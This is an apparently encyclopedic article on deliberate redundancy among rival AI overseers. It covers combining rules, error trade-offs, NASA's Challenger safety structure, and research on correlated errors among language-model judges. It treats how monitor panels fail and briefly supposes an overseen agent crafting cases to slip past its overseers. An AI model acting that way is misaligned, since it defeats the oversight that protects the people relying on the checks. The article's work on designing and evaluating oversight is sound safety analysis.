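# Deliberate redundancy among rival AI systems as a safety design

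## What it means to give rival AI systems the same job

Deliberate redundancy among rival AI systems means giving the same checking task to several systems from competing developers, although one working system would be enough. An institution that uses this form of oversight expects each system to be wrong some of the time and hopes they will be wrong at different times. The idea is older than AI. Engineers have relied on spare parts to keep aircraft and computers running since the 1950s, and scholars of public administration have argued since 1969 about whether governments should build similar redundancy into their agencies.

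Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that acts through software instead of only answering questions, manage its customer database. The agent proposes to delete 40,000 records that it has classed as duplicates. Before the command runs, three other AI systems from three competing developers each receive the command, the agent's stated reason and a sample of the records. Each system approves the command or raises an alarm without seeing the others' answers, and the company's software then either runs the deletion or holds it for a person to review.

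Each of the three checking systems is an overseer, and together they form a panel. The company is the principal, which assigns the task and acts on the verdicts. An overseer commits a miss if it approves the deletion when the 40,000 records are live accounts, and raises a false alarm if it objects when they are duplicates. The company also needs a combining rule to turn three verdicts into one action. It might hold the deletion if any overseer objects, or only if two do.

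### Overlap as waste

An accountant might see the second and third overseers as a waste of money, as would most government reformers for most of the twentieth century. *Coordination Without Hierarchy* (Chisholm, 1992) describes repeated reorganisations of the US federal government, from the Keep Commission of 1904–09 to the President's Reorganization Project of 1977–80, in which consolidation was the usual remedy. The same preference was common in local politics. When a California legislator proposed merging two Los Angeles transit bodies, he complained of "duplication of efforts, overlapping jurisdiction" and a lack of accountability. The committee passed his bill 22 to 0, and the state assembly passed it 65 to 0.

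Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* says the dominant academic position is also that policymakers should cut redundancy as far as they can. Doran reports that in 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted more than a hundred programmes for surface transportation, 82 for teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. He traces this overlap mostly to congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions, each of which gains by having its own programmes, rather than to a decision by Congress that the overlap was useful.

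The complaint has substance. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) describes how military services, contractors and members of Congress push for overlapping weapons programmes that serve their own budgets. In the 1950s the US Air Force had the Thor missile and the Army had the Jupiter, and one general thought the two were about as alike as a Ford and a Chevrolet.

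### Landau's reply

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, published in 1969 by Martin Landau, a political scientist at the City University of New York, is still the starting point for the subject. It opens with a flight on which the pilot announced a mechanical failure soon after take-off. The aircraft landed safely, and the pilot told Landau that something had gone wrong with the rudder and that he had made up for it with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that people can rely on an airliner because it is "a very redundant system".

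On this view, reformers who wanted each public task to have exactly one agency were designing an aircraft without those other features. Their ideal organisation works only if every unit works. Landau, quoted at length in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), countered that an organisation can be more reliable than any of its parts, and that modest additions of redundancy greatly improve reliability.

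Failures are independent when the failure of one part makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. If each part fails independently with probability *p* and a single working part is enough, a system of two parts fails with probability *p*², and a system of three with probability *p*³. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the standard engineering example, in which two parts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period form a system with a 1 in 100 million chance of failing.

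That calculation assumes that everyone can see which part has failed. Often nobody can, and this was the problem that the mathematician John von Neumann took up. His lectures, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, supplied the proof that Landau leaned on. The procedure is to feed the same information to several identical machines and take the majority's answer as true. With three machines, each wrong with probability *p*, the majority is wrong when exactly two machines err, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or when all three do, which has probability *p*³. The sum is

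3*p*² − 2*p*³.

When machines are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting leaves the error rate unchanged if each machine is wrong 50% of the time, and raises it if each is wrong more often than that. For example, machines that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a majority that is wrong about 65% of the time.

The part that counts the votes can fail too, and a system that ends in one deciding part can never be more reliable than that part. If the counter reports the wrong result with probability *e*, the error of the whole system becomes *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³). With a counter that errs 1% of the time, the 2.8% rises to about 3.7%. Von Neumann showed that when the arrangement repeats over many stages, the error settles a little above *e*, and that if *e* is one sixth or more, the process degenerates into noise.

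Von Neumann found a way around this limit. He carried every message on a large bundle of lines and read the bundle as a "yes" only when nearly all its lines agreed, so that no single component could spoil the result. Landau's phrase about "any arbitrarily high reliability" fits this stronger construction, but not quite the company with the database. A deletion either runs or does not, so at some point the panel's verdicts have to pass through one piece of software or one person, and the whole system can be no more reliable than that last step.

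Landau's other argument may be the better one for AI oversight. He argued that an organisation with the fewest possible parts cannot detect its own errors, because it has nothing to compare its results with. He therefore wanted competing strategies to run separately but simultaneously, each as a kind of experiment. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this to American weapons planning, where officials commit to a single programme for decades and then have no alternative to judge it against. Rocket launches show how an alternative helps. The Pentagon was paying over $400 million a launch on average, and it became clear only when SpaceX built a rival rocket that a launch could cost under $100 million.

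In the database case, a lone overseer's approval looks the same whether it is right or wrong. If three overseers split two to one, the company learns before the records are gone that at least one of them has made a mistake. This benefit requires overseers that sometimes disagree, but it does not depend on multiplying small probabilities.

Landau later took a harder position. In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) called efficiency the most pernicious doctrine ever imposed on public administration. One of their examples was Chrysler, which eliminated its parts inventory to save money and then suffered a strike that idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. But they accepted that there is an optimal level of spending on reliability, and they wanted redundancy where a single failure could bring down the whole programme. They wrote that this is why a Boeing 747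 has three inertial navigation systems. A reader of Acquisition Talk's 2022 post made a related point about Robert McNamara, the defence secretary the post criticised, whose budgeting system was meant to expose duplication. McNamara's Pentagon also favoured the nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, a very expensive form of redundancy, because its analysts judged that the Soviet threat required it.

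### Duplication, overlap and their neighbours

Landau's title contains both "duplication" and "overlap", which are different designs. Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, a study of Apache helicopter crews, takes the definitions from earlier research on high-reliability organisations. In duplication, two units perform the same function, while in overlap they share only some functional areas. Landau's own landing was a case of overlap, since the aircraft had no second rudder and the pilot landed it using parts that normally served other purposes. The three overseers in the database case are a duplication because each gets the whole request. They would overlap instead if one checked for lost data, another for breaches of privacy law and the third for cost, and a wrongful deletion happened to show up in two of those checks.

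In 1986 the political scientist Allan Lerner published an article titled *There Is More Than One Way to Be Redundant*, and later writers have distinguished still more kinds of redundancy. They have not agreed on one theory of it, and *Redundancy in Disaster Response Systems* (2017) describes the existing theories as contradictory. Downer's distinction between spares that share the load and spares that sit idle matters here too, because an idle spare can break without anyone noticing. Blanken and Lepore classify redundancy by whether the units are identical or different, and by whether the principal uses everything they produce or only the best of it. Both distinctions carry over well to AI.

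| Type, in Blanken and Lepore's terms | Units | Output used | Military example | Counterpart with AI overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True redundancy | Identical | Best only | Parallel paths in a communications network | One model reads the same request several times; one catch is enough |
| Expanded capacity | Identical | All | US armoured divisions, raised from 5 to 16 in the Second World War | More copies of one model, each reading different requests |
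| Portfolio diversification | Different | All | German fighters and anti-aircraft guns | Different models each list faults, and the company fixes every fault on every list |
| Mission overlap | Different | Best only | The nuclear triad | Different models read the same request; one alarm holds it |

The database panel belongs in the last row if a single alarm is enough to stop the deletion. (The label "mission overlap" is unfortunate, since its units have identical tasks, which is duplication in the sense above.) A panel that votes fits less neatly, because a vote combines every verdict into one answer.

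Dividing a job into parts is one of two common arrangements that look like a panel of rivals but protect much less. If only the privacy overseer can recognise a privacy breach, any breach it misses goes undetected, however many other overseers there are. Dividing the work can also add ways to fail. According to Acquisition Talk, a process of 100 steps, each of which works 99% of the time, succeeds from end to end only 36.6% of the time. Specialised overseers can't back each other up, but they may still be worth having because each can be better at its own subject.

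Asking one model several times can catch random errors. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can approve a request on one reading and object to it on the next. If an overseer misses 10% of harmful requests, and each miss is due to chance on that reading, two readings together miss only 1%. But if the model always gets the same tenth of harmful requests wrong, a hundred readings still miss 10%. Real models presumably fall somewhere between. Von Neumann could use identical machines because he was guarding against components that malfunction at random. His majority vote would not have caught a flaw in their common design.

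### Two meanings of "rival"

The main reason to put rival systems on a panel is that systems from different developers seem likely to have different flaws. But "rival" can mean two things. It can mean that the companies compete commercially. Three developers may compete for the same customers while their models, once installed as overseers, gain nothing by outdoing one another. It can also mean that the systems themselves have opposed rewards, because a developer or a principal has set up training or scoring so that one system earns credit for exposing an error that the other let through. A single company can do that with two copies of its own model.

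A panel can have either kind of rivalry, both or neither, and the two offer different benefits. Commercial rivalry might bring different training data and methods, and so different mistakes. The Thor and the Jupiter suggest that this is not guaranteed, since two services competed hard and produced nearly the same missile. Opposed rewards might make systems search harder for errors, even if they share most of their blind spots. In the 1980s, Jonathan Bendor took Landau's question of whether competition adds anything to plain duplication and applied it in a study of transit agencies.

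### What the argument needs

Landau's case carries over to a panel of AI systems only if the systems fail independently, because every formula above multiplies probabilities. Downer describes the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its maiden flight in 1996. Its guidance computer received a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to an identical computer, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason. Separate parts can also fail together because the same thing happens to all of them. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to read the signs of one as an instrument fault.

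If three overseers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of harmful requests will get past all three. But if they share a weakness that causes all three to miss the same 3% of harmful requests, at least 3% will get through, thirty times as many. Adding a fourth overseer with the same weakness would not lower that minimum.

The members also have to keep trying when they have backups. Von Neumann could hold *p* fixed while he added machines because a vacuum tube does not fail more often when there is another tube beside it. But Scott Sagan has argued that backups can make people less careful. For AI overseers, the relevant miss rate is therefore the one measured while they work as a panel. A principal that measured each overseer alone and then multiplied the miss rates would be assuming that being on a panel does not change them.

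Finally, somebody or something must be able to act on disagreement. When an airliner loses an engine, Downer notes, an electronic supervisor detects the failure, cuts the fuel, adjusts the rudder and compensates for the missing thrust. Engineers cannot back up such supervisors indefinitely, because each backup would need another supervisor, so some of them have to work without a backup. The company with the database faces the same problem. Its software has to send a two-to-one split to someone with the authority to pause the deletion, time to check the records and some way to tell which overseer is right. If the company usually lets such deletions proceed because two overseers approved them, the third adds expense but very little safety.

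## How the rule for combining verdicts trades misses against false alarms

The company with the database can decide in advance how to handle a two-to-one split by choosing a combining rule. It can hold a deletion when any overseer objects, when a majority objects, or only when all three object. In the example below, the same three overseers miss 1 harmful case in 1,000 under one rule and 271 in 1,000 under another.

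Every figure below depends on the assumption that the overseers err independently, both among harmful cases and among harmless ones. Models from different companies tend to miss the same cases, which violates this assumption. If three overseers always made the same mistakes, every combining rule would give the same result as a single overseer. Real panels usually fall between independent and identical errors, so assuming independence exaggerates both the benefits and the drawbacks of a rule.

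### Three rules and their error rates

Suppose that each of *n* overseers misses a harmful case with probability *m* and wrongly flags a harmless one with probability *f*.

If any single alarm stops a case, a harmful case gets through only when all *n* overseers miss it, which has probability *m*ⁿ. Redundancy looks powerful because this probability shrinks as *n* grows. But a harmless case also needs all *n* overseers to approve it, which has probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which grows with every overseer the company adds.

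Requiring a unanimous vote to stop a case swaps the formulas for misses and false alarms. All *n* overseers must wrongly flag a harmless case to stop it, so the false-alarm rate is *f*ⁿ. A harmful case gets through if even one overseer misses it, so the miss rate is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

When three systems decide by majority vote, von Neumann's formula gives a miss rate of 3*m*² − 2*m*³ and a false-alarm rate of 3*f*² − 2*f*³.

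All three rules are cases of one formula, which the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, use for organisations that accept or reject projects. They count approvals, but the formula works equally well for alarms. If each overseer raises an alarm with probability *a*, and at least *t* alarms stop the case, the case stops with probability

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *a*ʲ (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *t* to *j* = *n*,

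where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* overseers out of *n*. Setting *a* to *f* gives the false-alarm rate. Setting *a* to 1 − *m* gives the share of harmful cases that the panel catches, and the rest are misses.

Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. They check a million cases, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Rule | Harmful cases missed, of 1,000 | Harmless cases stopped, of 999,000 | Harmful share of all stopped cases |
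|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Any alarm stops the case | 1 | about 142,500 | 0.7% |
| A majority stops it | 28 | about 7,240 | 12% |
| Only a unanimous panel stops it | 271 | about 125 | 85% |

The majority rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single overseer. The other two rules each improve one error rate and worsen the other. Under the any-alarm rule, the panel stops one harmless case in seven, and only about one in 144 of the cases it stops is harmful. Under the unanimous rule, almost every alarm is real, but the panel misses nearly three times as many harmful cases as a single overseer would.

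### How much a miss has to cost

None of these rules is best in general. It helps to sort the million cases by how many alarms they draw.

| Alarms | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Chance that the case is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about 856,500 | about 1 in 857,000 |
| One | 27 | about 135,200 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Two | 243 | about 7,120 | about 1 in 30 |
| Three | 729 | about 125 | 85% |

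Switching from the unanimous rule to the majority rule also stops the two-alarm cases. That catches 243 more harmful cases and stops 7,120 more harmless ones, or about 29 false alarms for each extra catch. Switching from the majority rule to the any-alarm rule catches only 27 more harmful cases, with about 5,000 more false alarms for each. The majority rule therefore does the least total damage if one miss is as bad as 29 to 5,000 false alarms. If a miss is worse than that, the company should stop a case on any alarm.

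If holding a harmless deletion costs $10 of staff time, the any-alarm rule saves money if a wrongful deletion costs more than about $50,000. Losing 40,000 live customer accounts would presumably cost more, so the company should hold such a deletion on a single alarm. An overseer panel that checks outgoing emails for rudeness probably shouldn't hold an email on a single alarm.

Sah and Stiglitz show that, in a committee of fixed size, requiring more votes to approve a project reduces wrong acceptances only by increasing wrong rejections. Majority rule is optimal when each member is equally prone to both errors and a project picked at random would neither gain nor lose money on average. In the example above, the second condition holds only if a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, because harmless cases are 999 times as common.

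They also conclude that, where the best rule is neither extreme, the required number of approvals should rise as the committee grows, but by less than one for each new member. The any-alarm rule breaks this guidance because it requires approval from every new member. If two alarms out of five stop a case, a panel of five overseers misses about 0.5 harmful cases in 1,000 and stops about 22,600 harmless ones. The panel of three that acted on any alarm missed 1 and stopped about 142,500. The larger panel needs more reviews, but it makes fewer errors of both kinds only because the company changed the rule when it added the overseers.

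*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) sets up the same problem for AI systems that decide whether to certify a claim, merge code or release an answer. Accepting a bad proposal and rejecting a good one do different kinds of harm. In that paper the voting threshold also depends on correlations between errors, which can differ between good and bad proposals, so the cut-offs of 29 and 5,000 would change for a real panel. "Type I" means accepting a bad proposal in the 2026 paper but rejecting a good one in Sah and Stiglitz, so the same sentence about Type I errors can give opposite advice.

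### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for majority voting is a theorem from 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

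The assumption of competence is harder for an oversight panel to satisfy than it looks. When only one case in a thousand is harmful, an overseer that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. But it would fail the stricter test in the conditional version of the theorem, which requires a judge to be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents this version as a repair to the independence assumption.

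Suppose three overseers each miss 60% of harmful cases but wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones. Each is right about 99% of the time. A majority vote stops about 300 harmless cases in the million, down from 9,990 with one overseer, and raises overall accuracy to 99.9%. But it misses 648 harmful cases, up from 600. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the panel was better, even though it let more harmful deletions through.

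Another problem is that keeping the overseers apart doesn't guarantee that their verdicts are independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but votes can still go wrong together because they have common causes, such as shared evidence. The three database overseers never see each other's answers, but they all see the same sample of records. If that sample happens to contain only true duplicates, it will mislead all three.

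The conditional version of the theorem deals with this by grouping cases with the same common causes and treating each group separately. Given the same misleading sample, the overseers' remaining errors might well be independent. But then the other assumption fails, because overseers with misleading evidence are more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose 5% of harmful deletions come with a misleading sample, and each overseer misses 90% of those. A majority of three would miss about 97% of them, and a bigger panel would miss even more. About 50 in every 1,000 harmful deletions would get through, however many overseers voted.

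The encyclopedia rejects the promise of near-certainty but concludes that larger groups can still be expected to do better than smaller ones if their members are competent more often than not. That is reasonable for elections and juries but less reassuring for a safety panel, because an overseen agent trying to get something past the panel might produce exactly the cases that mislead its members.

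### NASA before and after Challenger

Landau's case for redundancy mostly covered one kind of failure, in which a system does not work when needed. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), C. F. Larry Heimann, a political scientist at Michigan State University, extended the argument to false alarms as well. He applied the result to NASA before and after January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven.

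NASA can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by holding back a safe one. In a serial structure, every unit in a chain must approve the launch. This guards against unsafe launches, because any unit that spots a danger can stop the countdown, but it makes needless delays more common. In a parallel structure, one unit's approval is enough, so needless delays are rarer but unsafe launches are more common. Whether adding a unit makes NASA more reliable therefore depends on how NASA connects it to the others and on which mistake NASA fears more.

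Sah and Stiglitz calculated the error rates for two reviewers in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). In the serial arrangement, which they call a hierarchy, a project is accepted only if both reviewers approve it. In the parallel arrangement, which they call a polyarchy, one approval is enough. If each reviewer independently approves a bad project with probability *p*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, a hierarchy accepts 1% of bad projects and a polyarchy accepts 19%.

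The database panel behaves the same way. Under the any-alarm rule the overseers are in series, because a deletion has to pass all of them. Adding a fourth would cut misses from 1 to 0.1 per thousand harmful cases but block roughly 43,000 more deletions per million harmless cases. Under the unanimous rule the overseers are in parallel, because one approval lets the deletion run. A fourth would raise misses from 271 to 344 per thousand harmful cases and prevent only about 119 false alarms per million harmless ones, which is a very bad trade if the records matter.

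The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that NASA had an "extensive and redundant safety program" during and after the Apollo moon programme, but that it had become ineffective by 1986. The Chief Engineer, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of the working week on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster rockets, the head of reliability reported to the official in charge of developing the hardware. A crew safety panel that had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 ceased to exist in 1981. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference with the booster's manufacturer the night before the launch.

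In Heimann's terms, NASA had removed units from the series, or left them in place without the power to stop anything. A unit without that power is easy to overlook because the organisation chart stays the same. If one of the three database overseers approved everything, the any-alarm panel would miss 10 harmful cases in a thousand instead of 1, and false alarms would fall from about 142,500 to about 97,400. The company would notice the shorter queue within days but might take years to notice the extra misses. NASA's managers seem to have faced a similar temptation. The commission thought the safety offices had shrunk, at a time when the flight rate was rising, because people believed that "routine" shuttle flights needed less checking.

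Challenger is weaker evidence about how many reviewers should have to agree, because the safety staff took no part in the launch decision. The commission's evidence does support the more basic point that a company should count only the overseers that receive the case and can stop it. NASA made a similar error about hardware. Its paperwork often listed the booster joint that failed as having a backup, although the agency had officially classed it since 1982 as a part without one.

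After the accident, NASA set up a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. An independent office with the power to object adds a unit in series, so it should make unsafe launches rarer and delays more common. That trade is sensible for crewed launches, but not for every agency's decisions. Heimann's *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies* later compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, which had to decide on new AIDS drugs when approving a harmful drug or holding back an effective one could kill patients.

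### What to do with a split verdict

A fixed rule discards some of the information in the panel's verdicts. Under the majority rule, two alarms stop the deletion just as three do, although two indicate about a 3% chance of harm and three indicate an 85% chance. The company could instead let unanimous verdicts take effect automatically and handle split verdicts differently.

The simplest policy is to stop whenever the overseers disagree, which is the any-alarm rule. It makes sense when waiting does little harm and a wrong action would do permanent harm. If a company delays a deletion for a few days, for example, it loses only some storage space. The policy makes much less sense when the agent has asked to disconnect a server that hackers are using, because stopping that action is dangerous.

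The company could also send split verdicts to a person. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a specification for modelling organisations of people and AI agents, includes a rule under which a human arbitrates any disagreement. In the running example, the human would have to decide about 142,600 cases, and the result would depend heavily on how good their judgment is.

| Treatment of split verdicts | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases stopped in the end | Human reviews |
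|---|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 28 | about 7,240 | 0 |
| A person decides every split and is wrong 10% of the time | 28 | about 14,400 | about 142,600 |
| A person decides every split and is wrong 2% of the time | about 6 | about 2,970 | about 142,600 |
| A person who is wrong 2% of the time decides two-alarm cases; one-alarm cases go ahead | about 33 | about 270 | about 7,360 |

Having a person who errs 10% of the time settle the split verdicts takes 142,600 reviews and misses just as many harmful cases as the majority vote did. When three equally good overseers split two to one, their majority is right as often as any one of them is, here 90% of the time on harmful cases and 95% on harmless ones. Two opposite verdicts cancel out and leave one overseer's opinion. A human arbiter therefore helps only if they are more accurate than a single overseer. That is not a safe assumption,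 and *Recursive Organization Improvement* models human error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

Even a very good arbiter would need almost 12,000 hours to complete 142,600 reviews at five minutes each, which is about a year of full-time work for six people. The arrangement in the last row of the table needs about 600 hours. It misses slightly more harmful cases than the majority vote but stops far fewer harmless ones. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes earlier work on such intermediate designs. They can reach combinations of the two error rates that neither a pure hierarchy nor a pure polyarchy can, but they have to consult more decision makers. The paper argues that mixing humans with AI achieves similar benefits at lower cost.

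*Recursive Organization Improvement* also includes a variant that sends the person a random 25% of the unanimous cases. If the overseers were independent, this would waste effort, because only one harmful case in the million gets three approvals, and the person would review about 214,000 cases for a one-in-four chance of finding it. But the company can't know that its overseers are independent, and their agreement doesn't prove it. If a shared weakness let 30 harmful cases through, a careful person would find seven or eight of them in the same sample, and the company would learn that the error rates it had calculated were wrong. A much smaller sample might be enough if the company focused it on the riskiest approvals.

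When overseers split, it is often better to gather evidence that none of them had. The database overseers saw only a sample of the records. The company could search all 40,000 for accounts with a recent login or payment, which takes seconds and needs no judgement. Suppose the search flags 99% of harmful deletions and 1% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the overseers' errors. After two alarms, a positive result raises the chance of harm from 1 in 30 to about 77%, and a clean result lowers it to about 1 in 2,900. A fourth overseer with the same sample would be less useful, because its alarm would raise the chance only to 38% and its approval would lower it only to about 1 in 280. Even those figures assume that the sample didn't mislead the overseer that had already approved.

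## Why AI systems from different companies miss the same cases

The calculations so far assume that overseers make mistakes independently of one another, but real models don't. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of culturally specific questions, includes a picture of camphor cubes with the question "Can I eat this?" in Tamil. Camphor is poisonous, but all three leading commercial models in the test mistook the cubes for sugar. A panel of those three would have approved eating them under any rule for combining their answers.

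In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, testing more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exams. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, each question has three wrong answers, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but they agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

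More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the Helm leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. On the second leaderboard, the difference was 6.6 points for models from the same company and 5 points for more accurate models. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because better models may tend to give wrong answers that are nearly right. But a principal that picks the best model from each of three developers is picking the models most likely to fail together.

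### Where shared errors come from

Overlapping training data is the most obvious cause. Every large developer trains on much of the public internet, so every model is likely to get wrong a fact that is rare or misstated there. *Pluralis v0.1* gives this as the probable reason for the camphor mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists it first among possible reasons why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini make similar forecasting errors. Their errors on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures overstate the problem, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction.

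The other two explanations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* are that developers all build on the transformer, the standard design for language models, and that they all adjust their models using human ratings of answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested part of this idea on judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. They trained three small models to pick the answer that people prefer, and the average correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Preference training alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the much higher correlations among leading models, although an experiment on small models can't settle what happens in large ones.

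Some models are also related by descent. A company can train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation, and the new model then learns the rival model's mistakes too. A company can also start from a model that another company has released, as NVIDIA did when it built a version of its Nemotron on Meta's Llama. Kim and colleagues found two Llama models, one derived from the other's language model, that chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. That figure is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the connection can't be identified from the answers alone. A principal that counts brand names to measure redundancy could therefore easily count one model twice.

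Finally, some cases are hard for every system. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. All 15 missed five of them, and across the test the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In two of the five, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and models tend to prefer a concrete option. Another depended on a document the models weren't given, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. A better model might get the first two right, but no model could reliably answer a question about a document it hadn't seen.

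Researchers have had little success in separating the causes of shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities and found that every model overestimated small numbers and underestimated large ones. After they removed that common tendency, the models' errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Similar training text, oddities in the questions and mistakes in the answer key could each produce this pattern. An audit suggested that the answer key was not the main cause, but there was not enough data to distinguish between the other two.

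The cheapest kind of panel is one model asked many times. In the same experiment, averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%, because almost all of the error was the same on every attempt.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different kind of grading system, and offers five possible causes that its data cannot distinguish. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using weaker models' results on the same questions, and the correlation among leading models on their main test barely changed. This is evidence against difficulty as the whole explanation, although strong models can still get questions wrong that weak models find easy.

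The cause of a shared error matters when choosing models for a panel, because a model with different training might recognise camphor, but changing the panel's members won't supply a missing document. These errors all arose without any contact between the models. Overseers that read one another's verdicts can also copy mistakes.

### Nine judges, about two votes

The usual measure of shared error is φ (phi), the correlation between two overseers' mistakes. If the first is wrong on a share *p*₁ of cases, the second on a share *p*₂, and both on a share *p*₁₂, then

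φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The numerator is the amount by which joint mistakes exceed what chance would produce. φ is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the two overseers err on exactly the same cases.

Correlation makes extra votes less informative. If each vote has variance *v*, the average of *k* independent votes has variance *v*/*k*. When every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance of the average is (*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would be equally variable:

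*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. On the main dataset the average φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The nine judges therefore supplied about as much information as two independent ones, and the first five provided nearly two effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would help very little, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

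The judges had to decide how sentences relate, for example whether one follows from another or contradicts it. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and treated the most common human label as correct. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but otherwise unrelated mistakes, to find out how well independent judges would have done.

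| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy if independent | Actual majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than predicted for judges whose errors were independent. It matched the best judge on one dataset and did clearly worse on the other two. Comparing it with the best judge understates the panel's value a little, because nobody can identify the best judge without a set of correct answers. On MNLI the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, so a principal gained an average of 4.5 points by using all nine judges instead of picking one at random. Manrique and colleagues got a similar result with 15 models on Colombian law, where a majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best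 model 90.5%.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors. When all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a predicted 0.02%.

Ambiguity in these items, which would make the "correct" label only the most popular opinion, explains little of the shortfall on MNLI. Kohli's simulation allowed for difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, and this accounted for only about 7% of it. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. By a rough estimate, ten human labellers supply between 4 and 5.8 effective votes, so people share errors too, but less than these models did.

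Pairs of judges from different companies were only slightly less correlated than pairs from the same company, with an average φ of 0.39 compared with about 0.44. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Anthropic and Google, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering increased the average correlation.

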